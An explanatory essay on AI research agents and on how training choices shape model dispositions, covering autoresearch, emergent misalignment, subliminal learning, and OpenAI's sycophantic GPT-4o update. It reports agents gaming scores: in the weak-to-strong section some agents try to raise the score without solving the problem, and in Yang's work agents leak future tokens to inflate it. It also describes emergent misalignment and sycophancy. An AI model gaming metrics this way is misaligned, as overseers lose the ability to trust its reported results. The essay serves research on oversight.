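*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy published in March, is one of the simplest loops of this kind. It gives an agent a small but real program for training a language model and lets it experiment. One file, which never changes, prepares the data and contains the evaluation. A second file, about 630 lines long, contains the model and the training loop, and the agent may rewrite any of it. The third is a page of plain English in which a person explains how the agent should do its research. The agent edits the training file, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

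In one session, reproduced in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List), the agent ran 83 experiments in about seven hours of training and kept 15 changes. It halved the batch size, added a short warm-up at the start of training, raised two learning rates and reduced how much earlier text some layers can use. Nearly all the kept changes labelled on the session's chart are new values for settings. The agent could have rewritten the whole file, but it mostly tuned settings, as a hyperparameter search does.

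A person set the five-minute time limit, presumably so that many experiments would fit into one night, and that choice also affected the finished model's settings. According to the chart's note, the smaller batch helped because it allowed "more steps", since a model that processes fewer examples per adjustment can make more adjustments in five minutes. An agent with an hour per run might well have settled on a different batch size.

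According to Garry's List, every change the agent kept helped, and it was right to discard the rest. But one short run per change can't rule out luck, and the rule for keeping changes lets the agent build on lucky ones as readily as on real improvements.

In his introduction, Karpathy jokes about a future in which agents claim to have reached the 10,205th generation of the code and nobody can check. In the repository he published, a person can read and change the instructions between sessions.

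### A hundred hypotheses in ten weeks

Safdar and Saadeldin used much the same keep-or-discard rule for far longer, asking the agent to improve an unusual image-recognition network. A vision transformer normally cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to let each patch draw information from the others. This network instead used attention between channels, each of which records where one visual feature appears in the image, and they told the agent not to use attention between patches at any stage. They chose the problem partly because the best-known recipes don't fit it, so the agent couldn't simply repeat them.

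The agent changed one thing at a time, trained the network, and recorded its reasoning and the result in a log. If accuracy rose, the changed network replaced the previous best. The work began on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then moved to CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, and ImageNet, with a thousand. The paper's record of human interventions has nine entries.

| When | What people did | What followed |
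|---|---|---|
| Start | Wrote the question, constraints, budget and loop rules | The agent began on CIFAR-10 |
| Early on | Told the agent to stop after submitting a job and wait | It stopped checking the job queue itself |
| After 42 hypotheses | Gave access to scientific papers, permitted code changes, required citations | Code changes rose from 5% to 76% of proposals |
| After CIFAR-10 | Allowed a larger network, moved to CIFAR-100, told the agent to re-tune | It reversed several earlier settings |
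| During CIFAR-100 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural ideas | Bold proposals came back only after prompts like this |
| During CIFAR-100 | Required a full reading of the log and a written synthesis | Later proposals were more coherent, in the researchers' view |
| Before ImageNet | Required bold ideas and supplied a menu of five directions | The agent adapted all five |
| Start of ImageNet | Changed the benchmark and the testing procedure | Two of 18 hypotheses succeeded |
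| End | Stopped the programme | |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose 26.9 points, from 69.7% to 96.6%, and the agent's first hypothesis accounted for 21.4 of those points (79.5%). That hypothesis was to add a feedforward sublayer, a small network that further processes the output of each attention step. Transformers normally have one, so the size of this gain mostly reflects how weak the starting network was.

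The agent's contribution looks smaller still in the log of individual hypotheses, which lists this one as a change to a configuration value, not to the code. This suggests that the starting program already contained the sublayer and the agent switched it on. The agent deserves some credit for doing so at the first attempt, but a random search with that switch in its search space would very probably have found it within a few runs.

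The gains soon shrank. Four of the first six hypotheses succeeded, with an average gain of 5.7 points, but only six of hypotheses 14 to 42 succeeded, with an average gain of about 0.2 points. The agent kept proposing sensible variations of the settings and never concluded that it had exhausted them. Safdar and Saadeldin got it out of this pattern by making the changes in the third row of the table, after which it began to adapt mechanisms from published papers.

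They conclude that the actions available to an agent affect its productivity over a long programme more than anything else. They concede, though, that they changed several things at once, so it isn't clear that access to papers made the difference. An agent newly allowed to change code will probably change more code anyway. The average successful change also shrank, from 0.29 points (leaving out the first hypothesis) to 0.19.

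The move to CIFAR-100 is better evidence that people were still correcting the loop. On CIFAR-10, the agent had gained 0.68 points by switching off two methods that blend training images. It kept that setting for the harder dataset without comment. After the researchers told it to re-tune, it tried mild blending and gained 0.77 points.

### The rule behind the agent's caution

Computer scientists call a keep-or-discard rule greedy hill-climbing. It stops improving once no single change helps, even if a much better solution exists. Suppose that two changes to a network each lower its score when made alone, one by 0.2 points and the other by 0.1, but together raise it by 0.5. Safdar and Saadeldin's loop allowed only one change per experiment, so the agent would discard each change separately and never test the pair.

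Their agent mostly proposed small extensions of the best design so far, and they attribute most of this caution to the workflow. The workflow kept only that one design, ran one experiment at a time and gave the agent no way to return to an earlier design, and its instructions were to build on whatever was winning. They attribute the rest to the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it proposed only safe ones for several turns, even though the rules allowed another bold attempt, and it kept going back to the same well-known papers.

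This is plausible, but the argument needs another step, because the rule only determines which changes survive, and an agent could still propose something radical every time. The rule makes radical changes unrewarding, since they seldom work at the first attempt and the agent can't build on a change that has been discarded. An agent that rereads its log will see that small changes tended to succeed and radical ones tended to fail.

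It is hard to blame the rule alone for the ImageNet phase. By then the brief required bold structural ideas, and the agent wrote notes such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal would be another modification of the same component. Either the rule or the model's habits could explain this, and one run can't separate them. Safdar and Saadeldin did not compare the agent with a second agent, an alternative rule or a human researcher working on the same problem, and they offer their explanation as a hypothesis for others to test.

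If they are right, a human choice made the agent cautious, though nobody wanted it to be. They had adopted the rule for convenience, and had limited each experiment to one change so they could see what each change did. In Dretske's terms, the rule was a structuring cause of the caution, like the electrician's crossed wires.

The menu had a more deliberate influence. Its five directions were extra stages that compress the image, low-rank attention, sparse attention, a mixture of local and global attention, and linear or state-space methods of combining channels. The researchers presented them as illustrations and asked for new ideas, but the agent's 18 hypotheses included versions of all five. The larger of its two successes on ImageNet raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91% using low-rank attention, which approximates a large set of comparisons with a smaller one. People had named that direction,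 and the agent found a published method of that type, adapted it to channels and chose where in the network to put it.

Just listing a direction in the brief didn't have this effect. The agent didn't try several listed directions, including sparse attention and state-space methods, until the researchers explicitly prompted it to. It also reached some conclusions that no person had suggested. Image transformers usually work better with several attention "heads" operating in parallel, but the agent found in two tests that a single head worked better for channels, and kept it.

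The nine entries leave out some of the human work. An appendix describes a script that blocked the agent from training on a shared login computer, and another that simplified messages from the job queue after the agent mistook waiting jobs for running ones. It also mentions one to two hours a day of passive oversight while the programme was active, to watch for failures and get the agent moving again, which would come to 50 to 100 hours over fifty working days. The researchers didn't choose any hypotheses in that time, but they could notice when something went wrong. So the programme was far from wholly artificial in the correction sense, even during weeks with no entry in the record.

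### One researcher's taste, kept on file

People can also try to direct research agents without being present. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues built a loop modelled on autoresearch and found that it drifted towards refining its best result so far. Their new system, described in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), includes kkanbu, a record of one researcher's taste. It holds the researcher's stances, values and habits of reasoning as a network of linked notes, based on interviews. When an agent has to decide what to read, which experiment to run or what to investigate next, it asks kkanbu and gets an answer in the researcher's voice.

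Before each experiment in the loop, an agent also fills in a card with a prediction and the result that would refute it. Nobody can change either once the experiment has begun.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop twice, once with kkanbu and once without, to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a forest of posts. The robot trained at one density of posts and was then tested at six. Its score was a weighted average of its success rates, with the densest forest counting two and a half times as much as the sparsest.

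| | With the taste record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed hypotheses that failed | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best trained robot controller | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments on adapting a finished controller | 5 | 0 |

The agents in the two versions were about equally willing to admit failure. In the run without kkanbu, an agent recorded an improvement of 2.6 points as a failed prediction because its card had required three. The cards and the division of work among the agents were apparently enough to stop the drift without a record of anyone's taste.

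The best trained controller also came from the run without kkanbu. The robots were learning from a program that planned routes for them. After two failed experiments, an agent worked out that the program had never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded steps, so no robot could learn from it to sidestep a post. The agent added sidestepping and braking to the program, and robots trained on the new examples scored 91.0.

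The taste record did change where the agents looked. It described four areas that interested the researcher, including adapting a controller after training. Only the run with kkanbu explored that area, and it produced a filter that slows the robot when its path leads towards a post. The filter raised one controller's score from 87.5 to 92.4 without further training. Some of that gain may be luck, since the agents tried five values for the filter's main setting and picked the best using the same densities on which the score was measured.

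The researcher's intention only partly determined the filter. The researcher was interested in adapting finished controllers, and through the stored notes that interest influenced a decision the researcher never saw. But kkanbu proposed the filter's design, which nobody had in mind during the interviews. As with the friend who buys a green car, the delegated part of the choice belongs to whoever or whatever made it.

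The comparison is limited because a different researcher operated each version, so the operators could account for differences between the runs. The shared instructions and scoring formula also built in much of the same taste, for instance by weighting dense forests so heavily. Because both versions included human taste, the experiment can't show what would happen to a loop without it.

Zhang and colleagues also credit kkanbu with carrying lessons between lines of research. In the run without it, seven separate lines reached the same diagnosis of the teacher before one of them acted on it. That benefit may have little to do with taste, since the lines had no access to one another's failures and an ordinary shared notebook might have helped just as much.

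### Asking an agent to tune

Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) tested a shared notebook of this kind in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*. They studied two agent systems, AIDE and ML-Master, on nine tasks that involved predicting an outcome, such as a wine's quality, from a table of data. Both systems keep a branching tree of programs and try to improve the promising ones. In AIDE, 46% of attempts ran into a bug that had already appeared on another branch in the same session. When Au and colleagues gave all branches a common list of known bugs and fixes, that share fell to 8%, and the number of runs that would have placed in the top tenth of human competitors rose from 22 to 38 out of 90.

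Their other experiment tested ways to get agents to tune hyperparameters, because the agents often stopped without doing so even when they had plenty of time left. One method was a written instruction to establish a working baseline, run low-compute trials to find the settings that matter, and then tune those. Another changed the search reward. A language model graded the tuning in each program from 0 to 3, and the grade adjusted the score AIDE used to decide what to develop next. Poor tuning lowered the score throughout, but thorough tuning raised it only late in the session, so that the agent would explore widely first. A third method combined the two.

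In AIDE, all three improved results on seven of the nine tasks, by broadly similar amounts. On the wine task, the instruction improved the result by 0.100 and the rebuilt reward by 0.047. On the task with the largest effect, the gains were 0.384 and 0.387. A few sentences of instruction therefore worked about as well as rebuilding the reward, which is encouraging for people hoping to steer an agent in writing.

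The largest gains, though, probably came from helping the agent produce a valid answer rather than from better tuning. On that last task, only six of ten ordinary AIDE runs produced a valid answer, and those six averaged 0.969. If the four failures count as zero, the average over all ten is 0.581. Adding the combined remedy's reported gain of 0.388 gives 0.969, the same as the average of the successful runs. The same arithmetic works for the task with the second-largest gain. This explanation assumes that both comparisons used the same ordinary runs, which seems likely. If so, the advice to get a baseline working first may have mattered more than the advice to tune.

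In ML-Master, the new reward could make results worse. It pushed the agent towards a tuning method that crashed, and the system's memory recorded each crash but not its cause, so the agent kept trying variants of the same broken program. People had the same purpose with both agents, but the reward's effect depended on how ML-Master recorded crashes.

Written information can also fail to affect an agent's decisions. Au and colleagues inserted a deliberately misleading analysis of the data into the agents' context. AIDE acknowledged the analysis in 21% of cases, and it affected the agent's choice of variables in only 5%. This may not be a fault, since the agents' standing instructions ruled out exploratory analysis of that kind. All the tests used GPT-5-mini, a small model, because a larger one would have cost about ten times as much per token. Stronger models may respond differently.

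### When the score is clear, and when people have to judge

Research agents look most impressive when success is a number. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between the two models the training recovers:

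$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here *w* is the weak teacher's score, *c* is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers, and *s* is the strong model's score after learning from the weak teacher. If *w* is 60, *c* is 80 and *s* is 70, the strong model has recovered half the gap between *w* and *c*.

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97%, almost solving the problem on this measure. In the invented example, these results correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

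However, the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models. People wanted a method that would work on new models, but the score measured success on particular ones. Some agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem. No one could have told these attempts from discoveries by the final score alone, so people still had to read what the agents had done. This reading became more important once agents ran the experiments, because they can produce far more methods than two people can, and each method needs checking.

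*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less favourable result on questions without such a convenient score. In two case studies, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

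Two cases are very few, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to please with somebody else's answer. But unlike an evaluation file, they could object to anything in the work, including faults nobody had thought to measure. The contrast with Anthropic's experiment may therefore have less to do with the agents' ability than with how fully a score can measure what the researchers wanted.

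### Does the research environment hold the intention?

If agents do the experiments and people supply the problem and the score, perhaps people now express their intentions through the research environment. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, defines such an environment precisely enough to test this idea. It has two functions. The "context" function returns the language model's input, usually a working program to improve. The "value" function takes an idea, runs it in a sealed copy of that program, and returns a score. The agents may use any method to raise that score.

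Yang built two environments. In one, agents had to improve a method of teaching a small language model to solve mathematics problems. In the other, they had to train a small model as quickly as possible to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text.

| | Mathematics accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Agents' best | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human expert | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

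The agents beat the best human on mathematics by only 0.6 points. Luck may account for some of that margin, because the score was the highest validation accuracy reached at any point during training. The agents also nearly halved the original training time, but theirs was still more than nine times as long as the best human's.

These environments reflect much of what people wanted. People chose both problems, wrote the starting programs and set the time limits. During the search, they also used text-prediction accuracy after 25 minutes as a stand-in for training time, because runs of equal length are easier to manage. The agents' ideas ranged from new settings to new algorithms, but all were meant to improve the scores on these two problems.

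A language model is supposed to predict each token, a word or part of one, from the tokens before it. Several times during development, an agent changed the attention mechanism in a way that leaked information about later tokens, and the score improved. In response, Yang froze the evaluation settings and made the model generate one token at a time in the final test.

Those leaking models scored better on the environment's own measure. Yang could recognise them as failures only because he wanted something that the environment did not yet measure. If nobody had noticed the omission, a leaking model would have won. The rewritten test measures more of what he wanted, though still not all of it.

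Some important human choices also lie outside the environment as Yang defines it. Safdar and Saadeldin's keep-or-discard rule, for example, is part of the search rather than the problem. Two loops could share the same context and value function and still explore very differently, as the two runs with and without kkanbu did. In *DAGLoop* (2026) the user helps choose the method, a choice that autoresearch leaves to the agent. The system discusses objectives and constraints with the user, reads the literature and proposes a method, and it begins experimenting only after the user has confirmed both the direction and the method. In Bratman's terms, the user adopts the method as a means and so intends it as well as a good score.

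Agents can now build the environments as well. *Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes a system in which agents turned 1,000 published AI papers into research tasks. One agent reproduces a paper's main result. Another writes the problem statement and decides which metric to improve, which settings must stay fixed and what kinds of solution are allowed. A third packages the task so that it runs on any machine, and a fourth checks it. A language model also selected the papers, from an initial pool of 124,816, and no person reviewed any paper or task at any stage.

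One of the papers examined whether a transformer can train without normalisation, a standard step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. The builders used the same question with a smaller set of images, so that each attempt would take less compute. They required later agents to use the same data and a model of the same size, so that no agent could win just by training a larger model.

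According to Lu and colleagues, leading agents beat the human researchers' method in 74% of cases. The comparison favors the agents, because the task builders may shrink an experiment to save computing time. An agent can then fit its method to the small version, while the human method was designed for the full-sized one. Every released task passed the final check, but this is weak evidence of quality because passing was a condition of release. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers could reject an answer that missed the point of their question. The researchers behind these 1,000 papers could not, so if a builder chose the wrong metric, only another agent could catch the mistake.

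Human intentions still shape the system, but less directly for any particular task. The researchers who wrote the papers chose the questions for their own purposes. Lu and colleagues wrote general principles, such as that a task must leave room for improvement and must not presuppose the original method. An agent now chooses the metric for a given task, which Yang did himself. If people express what they want through the research environment, they do so here only in outline.

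Lu and colleagues also used the tasks to train a small model to propose research ideas, rewarding it based on the results of real experiments. On the typical new task, the trained model's ideas were about as good as those of leading models when a leading model carried them out. Agents had chosen the metrics behind the rewards that changed the small model's weights, and no one had reviewed the individual tasks. People had still decided that the model should learn to improve on published research.

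## Experiments on where dispositions come from: seeds, data, selection and written aims

Nobody reviewed the tasks that trained Lu and colleagues' small model, but even a complete review couldn't have revealed everything the model would do. Experimenters have traced some dispositions of finished models to the choices that produced them. People made many of those choices for unrelated reasons, and others came from a random number generator.

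### A hundred runs with the same score

BERT is a language model, released by Google in 2018, that developers fine-tuned for particular tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

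Every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences where a common shortcut fails. A model can do well on ordinary examples by assuming that one sentence implies another whenever the second uses only words from the first. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this, the best model was right 66% of the time and the worst was never right. The average was 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

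Nobody chose which of the 100 models would correctly interpret sentences about who visited whom, but chance doesn't explain all the results. On a passive version of the test, no model got more than 4% of the answers right. The models almost always treated sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying that the senators helped the managers. Since the random choices varied across the runs, the cause must be something the runs had in common, such as the training examples or the original BERT.

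*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 models. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. The models that use grammar ended up in one valley and the models that match words in another. Both valleys are about equally deep, so the loss doesn't favor either. McCoy and colleagues had suspected something like this, and thought the starting weights and the order of the examples could easily push a run toward either outcome.

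### What the score leaves open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that the problem is very common. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the kind it trained on:

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \approx \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) \big\}$$

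Here 𝓕 is the set of models that the procedure could produce, and *R*(*f*) is the average error of model *f* on such data. If the procedure responds only to *R*, it returns an arbitrary member of 𝓕\*. This is harmless if all the members behave alike on other data. To test whether they do, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in their random seeds and compared their behavior.

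| Models | Ordinary test | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 100 BERT models rating how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 BERT models working out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

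The occupation tests measured stereotyping. In the sentence test, for example, the researchers checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and by how much. They then compared these ratings for many occupations with American employment statistics. Some models relied on gender far more than others, although they were trained on the same text and were almost equally accurate.

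D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Models fine-tuned from the same version tended to resemble each other, especially in how they handled pronouns. A company that fine-tunes someone else's base model may therefore inherit traits that were set by chance in a training run it had no part in.

Choosing the run with the best score does little to change this. If scores and a trait both follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the best of 100 runs (about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score) will on average exceed the mean on that trait by

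$$2.51 \times \rho \text{ standard deviations}$$

In the sentence test, the correlation between accuracy and stereotyping was about 0.21, and the true figure may be zero. At 0.21, the most accurate model would on average be half a standard deviation more stereotyped than the other models. Its stereotyping would still vary about 98% as much as that of a run picked at random.

She may not gain much accuracy either, since a run can also score well by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs in which the smaller version of BERT was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs that did best on validation data were only 0.09% better than average on the test set.

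D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a bad trait raises the score. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so a network that looks for ink will do well on photographs from a clinic. Training therefore favours this shortcut whatever the seed. The household assistant's refusals could have arisen either way. If refusing to discuss knives raised the score, another 200 runs would probably produce the same fault, and the developer has to change the metric. If it had no effect on the score, some runs that scored equally well probably don't have the fault, and she can find them by asking a few harmless questions.

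BERT is tiny by current standards, and neither experiment used a conversational model. Newer experiments with chat models have found that some dispositions persist despite large changes in the training settings, while others depend completely on those settings.

### Bad advice about money

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took a chat model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and fine-tuned it on computer code with security holes. It began to give harmful answers to remarks that had nothing to do with code, such as "I am bored". They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with risky financial advice and bad advice about car maintenance, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

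Those data sets were bad on purpose, but a developer could cause the same problem by accident. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a public website and made two training sets, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on either set made the model misaligned on unrelated questions, though the effect was stronger with the downvoted answers.

They also tested whether different training settings could avoid the problem. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight model, on risky financial advice under five types of learning-rate schedule, some of which lowered the rate smoothly while others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run that had learned the financial advice better also gave safer answers on other topics. A big gap would have suggested that a model could learn the risky financial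 advice without its answers on other topics becoming less safe. The gaps shrank steadily as they added test questions, which we would expect if the gaps were mostly noise.

In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, random differences in the order of the examples and the final layer's starting weights were enough to change a model's disposition. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the data mattered far more than the schedule. A search over schedules could even increase misalignment, because in most of these experiments misalignment rose as the training loss fell. If the outer loop kept the run that had best learned the financial advice, it would tend to keep a more misaligned model.

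Zhang and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that training produces general misalignment more easily than misalignment in one subject, and that general misalignment is more stable. A model that has to give bad advice only about money must also learn not to give it about other subjects.

The original model still had some influence on which answers went wrong. On some questions, the fine-tuned models' answers remained almost entirely harmless. Zhang and colleagues could predict between 20% and 50% of the later variation in alignment scores from the original model's internal activity as it processed each question, before any fine-tuning on bad advice. The original model's developers can hardly have intended this, since they didn't know anyone would later fine-tune it on bad advice.

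The schedule experiment used only one model and one data set, and a search that could also change the examples or the loss might have avoided producing the broad disposition. But the experiment does show that a person can determine a broad disposition by choosing data for a narrow purpose. A company that trains on insecure code because it is cheap doesn't intend to produce a model that gives cruel answers to bored people, but a researcher who repeats the training to study those answers does, even if every example and setting is the same.

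### A setting meant to save memory

Subliminal learning is stranger, because a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often said "cat".

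Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, looked into when this happens. LoRA is a popular way to fine-tune a model with less memory. It leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and learns a small correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The rank, *r*, is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α scales the correction. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Developers usually choose the rank based on memory and accuracy, and have no reason to consider animals.

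Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before this training, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about animals.

| Rank | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 256 | 22.0% |

The best LoRA rank varied between animals (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and dolphins showed no effect at any rank. The effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. The random seed for the teacher's lists also mattered much more than the seed for the student's training.

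The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. For the wolf table, the researchers used a prompt that identified the student as Qwen in both training and testing. When they instead trained a rank-8 student with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt but only 0.9% with the Qwen prompt. A developer who tested this student only with the Qwen prompt would think it had no particular tendency to mention wolves.

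The title of Nief and colleagues' paper overstates their evidence. They mainly used two fairly small models, and found no effect in a third, Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but they fine-tuned those models through a service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose, so we can't tell whether LoRA was responsible.

If their account is right for models like these, a search over ranks could determine whether a model acquires a trait that nobody mentioned in the metric, the brief or the data. The search would choose the rank that best reproduced the lists of numbers, and that choice would also determine whether the model loved wolves. Here someone deliberately told the teacher to love wolves, but in an ordinary project that person might be a stranger who had published some data. Reading the examples wouldn't reveal the problem, though it might with insecure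 code. Research agents often train on text that models have written, so this is a realistic concern, and most traits would be much harder to spot than an obsession with wolves.

### The update called HH

A company can also cause an unwanted disposition by choosing the wrong model from several candidates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company released a version that was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

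OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, which uses a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

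An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 7 and a flattering one 5, while users score them 4 and 9. If users' scores make up 20% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 6.4 to 5.8. If someone raises that share to 40%, perhaps only to listen to users more, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 5.8.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the *New York Times*'s interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate models, kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tried these on a small share of users. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

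OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clearly staff identified the fault. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users, and three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions, and it released the model.

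The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT told him it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

People made or approved the important choices in this case, and none of them seems to have wanted a sycophantic model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, describes a default personality meant to be useful, supportive and respectful, and acknowledges that such qualities can have unintended side effects. The problem seems to be that user approval counted twice, first as part of the reward during training and then in choosing the winning candidate. A model that had learned to please users would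 naturally do well in a trial that measured whether users were pleased, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, makes the company's intentions a little harder to judge because it was also too flattering, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore knew about GG's flattery and tolerated it, but wasn't aiming for it. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

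OpenAI corrected HH within days because people were reading the complaints and could act on them. An automated loop that ranked candidates only by the user trial would have kept HH, and might have started the next update from it.

### A written aim and its route into training

OpenAI released HH even though the model's sycophancy went against the company's written aims. Its Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

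A document of this sort can influence a model only if something in training or selection depends on it. According to OpenAI, the Model Spec could influence its models in two ways. Agreement with it was one of the considerations behind the rewards, and the staff who tried out each model knew it well. But the new reward apparently outweighed that consideration, and the company overruled the staff. The Model Spec had no influence through the release tests, because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations to back them up. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

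The Model Spec may still have had an effect. Without it, the April model might have been worse, and the testers might not have objected. A laboratory could measure a specification's effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the rewards take account of the document, then comparing them on behaviour the document covers and behaviour it doesn't. One failed update can't replace that comparison, because several things changed at once and the company has published only its early assessment of which ones mattered.

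There is better evidence for aims that people have turned into measurements. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce a given safety failure with very little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and susceptibility to one way of tricking models into harmful answers. In a larger study from August 2026, we can see who decided what.

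### Ten failures and who chose them

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes research agents that tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner work.

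| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The ten failures and what counts as each | Chen and colleagues |
| The tests | Chen and colleagues, from public benchmarks |
| How to combine the scores | Chen and colleagues |
| What methods are forbidden | Chen and colleagues |
| Whether a particular method breaks the rules | Another copy of Claude |
| The training method and examples | The agents |
| The next experiment | The agents |
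| Which method to report | The scores, under a rule that Chen and colleagues wrote |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper, which nobody could change after the results came in. If the checking model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other agents could see it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

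As in the weak-to-strong experiment, the score for each test was the share of a gap that the method closed, here the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. The choice of mean matters because it can change which method wins. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero. A method that closes half the gap on all three scores 50% on both measures, so it wins only under the geometric mean. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

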